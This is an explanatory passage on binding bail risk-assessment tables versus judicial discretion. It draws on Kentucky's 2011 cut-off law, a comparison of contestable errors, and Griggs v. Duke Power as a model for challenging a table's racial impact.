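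Someone would still be responsible for a binding rule, and Kentucky's 2011 law shows how a legislature can choose a cut-off openly. The state's tool gave defendants up to 24 points, and the law recommended release without cash bail for anyone below 14, which covered about 90% of cases. Judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants without cash bail. According to Albright, a cut-off of about 4 would have matched their practice. Voters could see that the legislature wanted much more leniency and hold it to account for the results. To depart from the recommendation, a judge only had to give an official a brief reason by telephone, such as "flight risk".

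What a defendant can contest depends on the kind of error:

| Possible error | Under a binding public table | Under a judge's discretion |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong fact in the record | The lawyer can check each factor and recalculate the score | The lawyer can correct it, but may not know whether it mattered |
| Too much weight on a fact | Anyone can test the published points against past cases | The judge's weights are unstated and may vary from case to case |
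| A cut-off that is too strict | Voters or a court can challenge the rule for everyone | A later judge can set a different amount for this defendant |
| An unusual circumstance | The defendant has no remedy unless the rule allows exceptions | The judge can take it into account at once |

The advantages in the middle column depend on the court giving the defence enough time. A lawyer who gets the printout minutes before a hearing may not be able to check a record of a missed court date in another state. Under a binding table, that one entry could determine the order. A secret commercial formula would also remove most of the advantage of a written rule.

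Courts can strike down unwritten practices, as the Harris County ruling described in *Judging Risk* shows, but a challenger first has to prove how judges decide across many cases. The effects of a written table are easier to prove. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court rejected an employer's rule that employees needed a high school diploma for promotion, because the rule held back Black employees and had little to do with doing the job well. It did not matter that the employer applied the rule equally to everyone, or what the employer's motives were.

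A defendant could challenge a bail table in a similar way, by asking whether its points predict misconduct and whether another table would serve the court as well with less harm to one racial group. The law offers defendants only limited help in making this argument. Arnold and colleagues explain that individuals can't sue to enforce the federal rules on discriminatory effects that apply to courts receiving federal money, so a challenge depends on the federal authorities. A county can run the same test on past cases before making the table binding.
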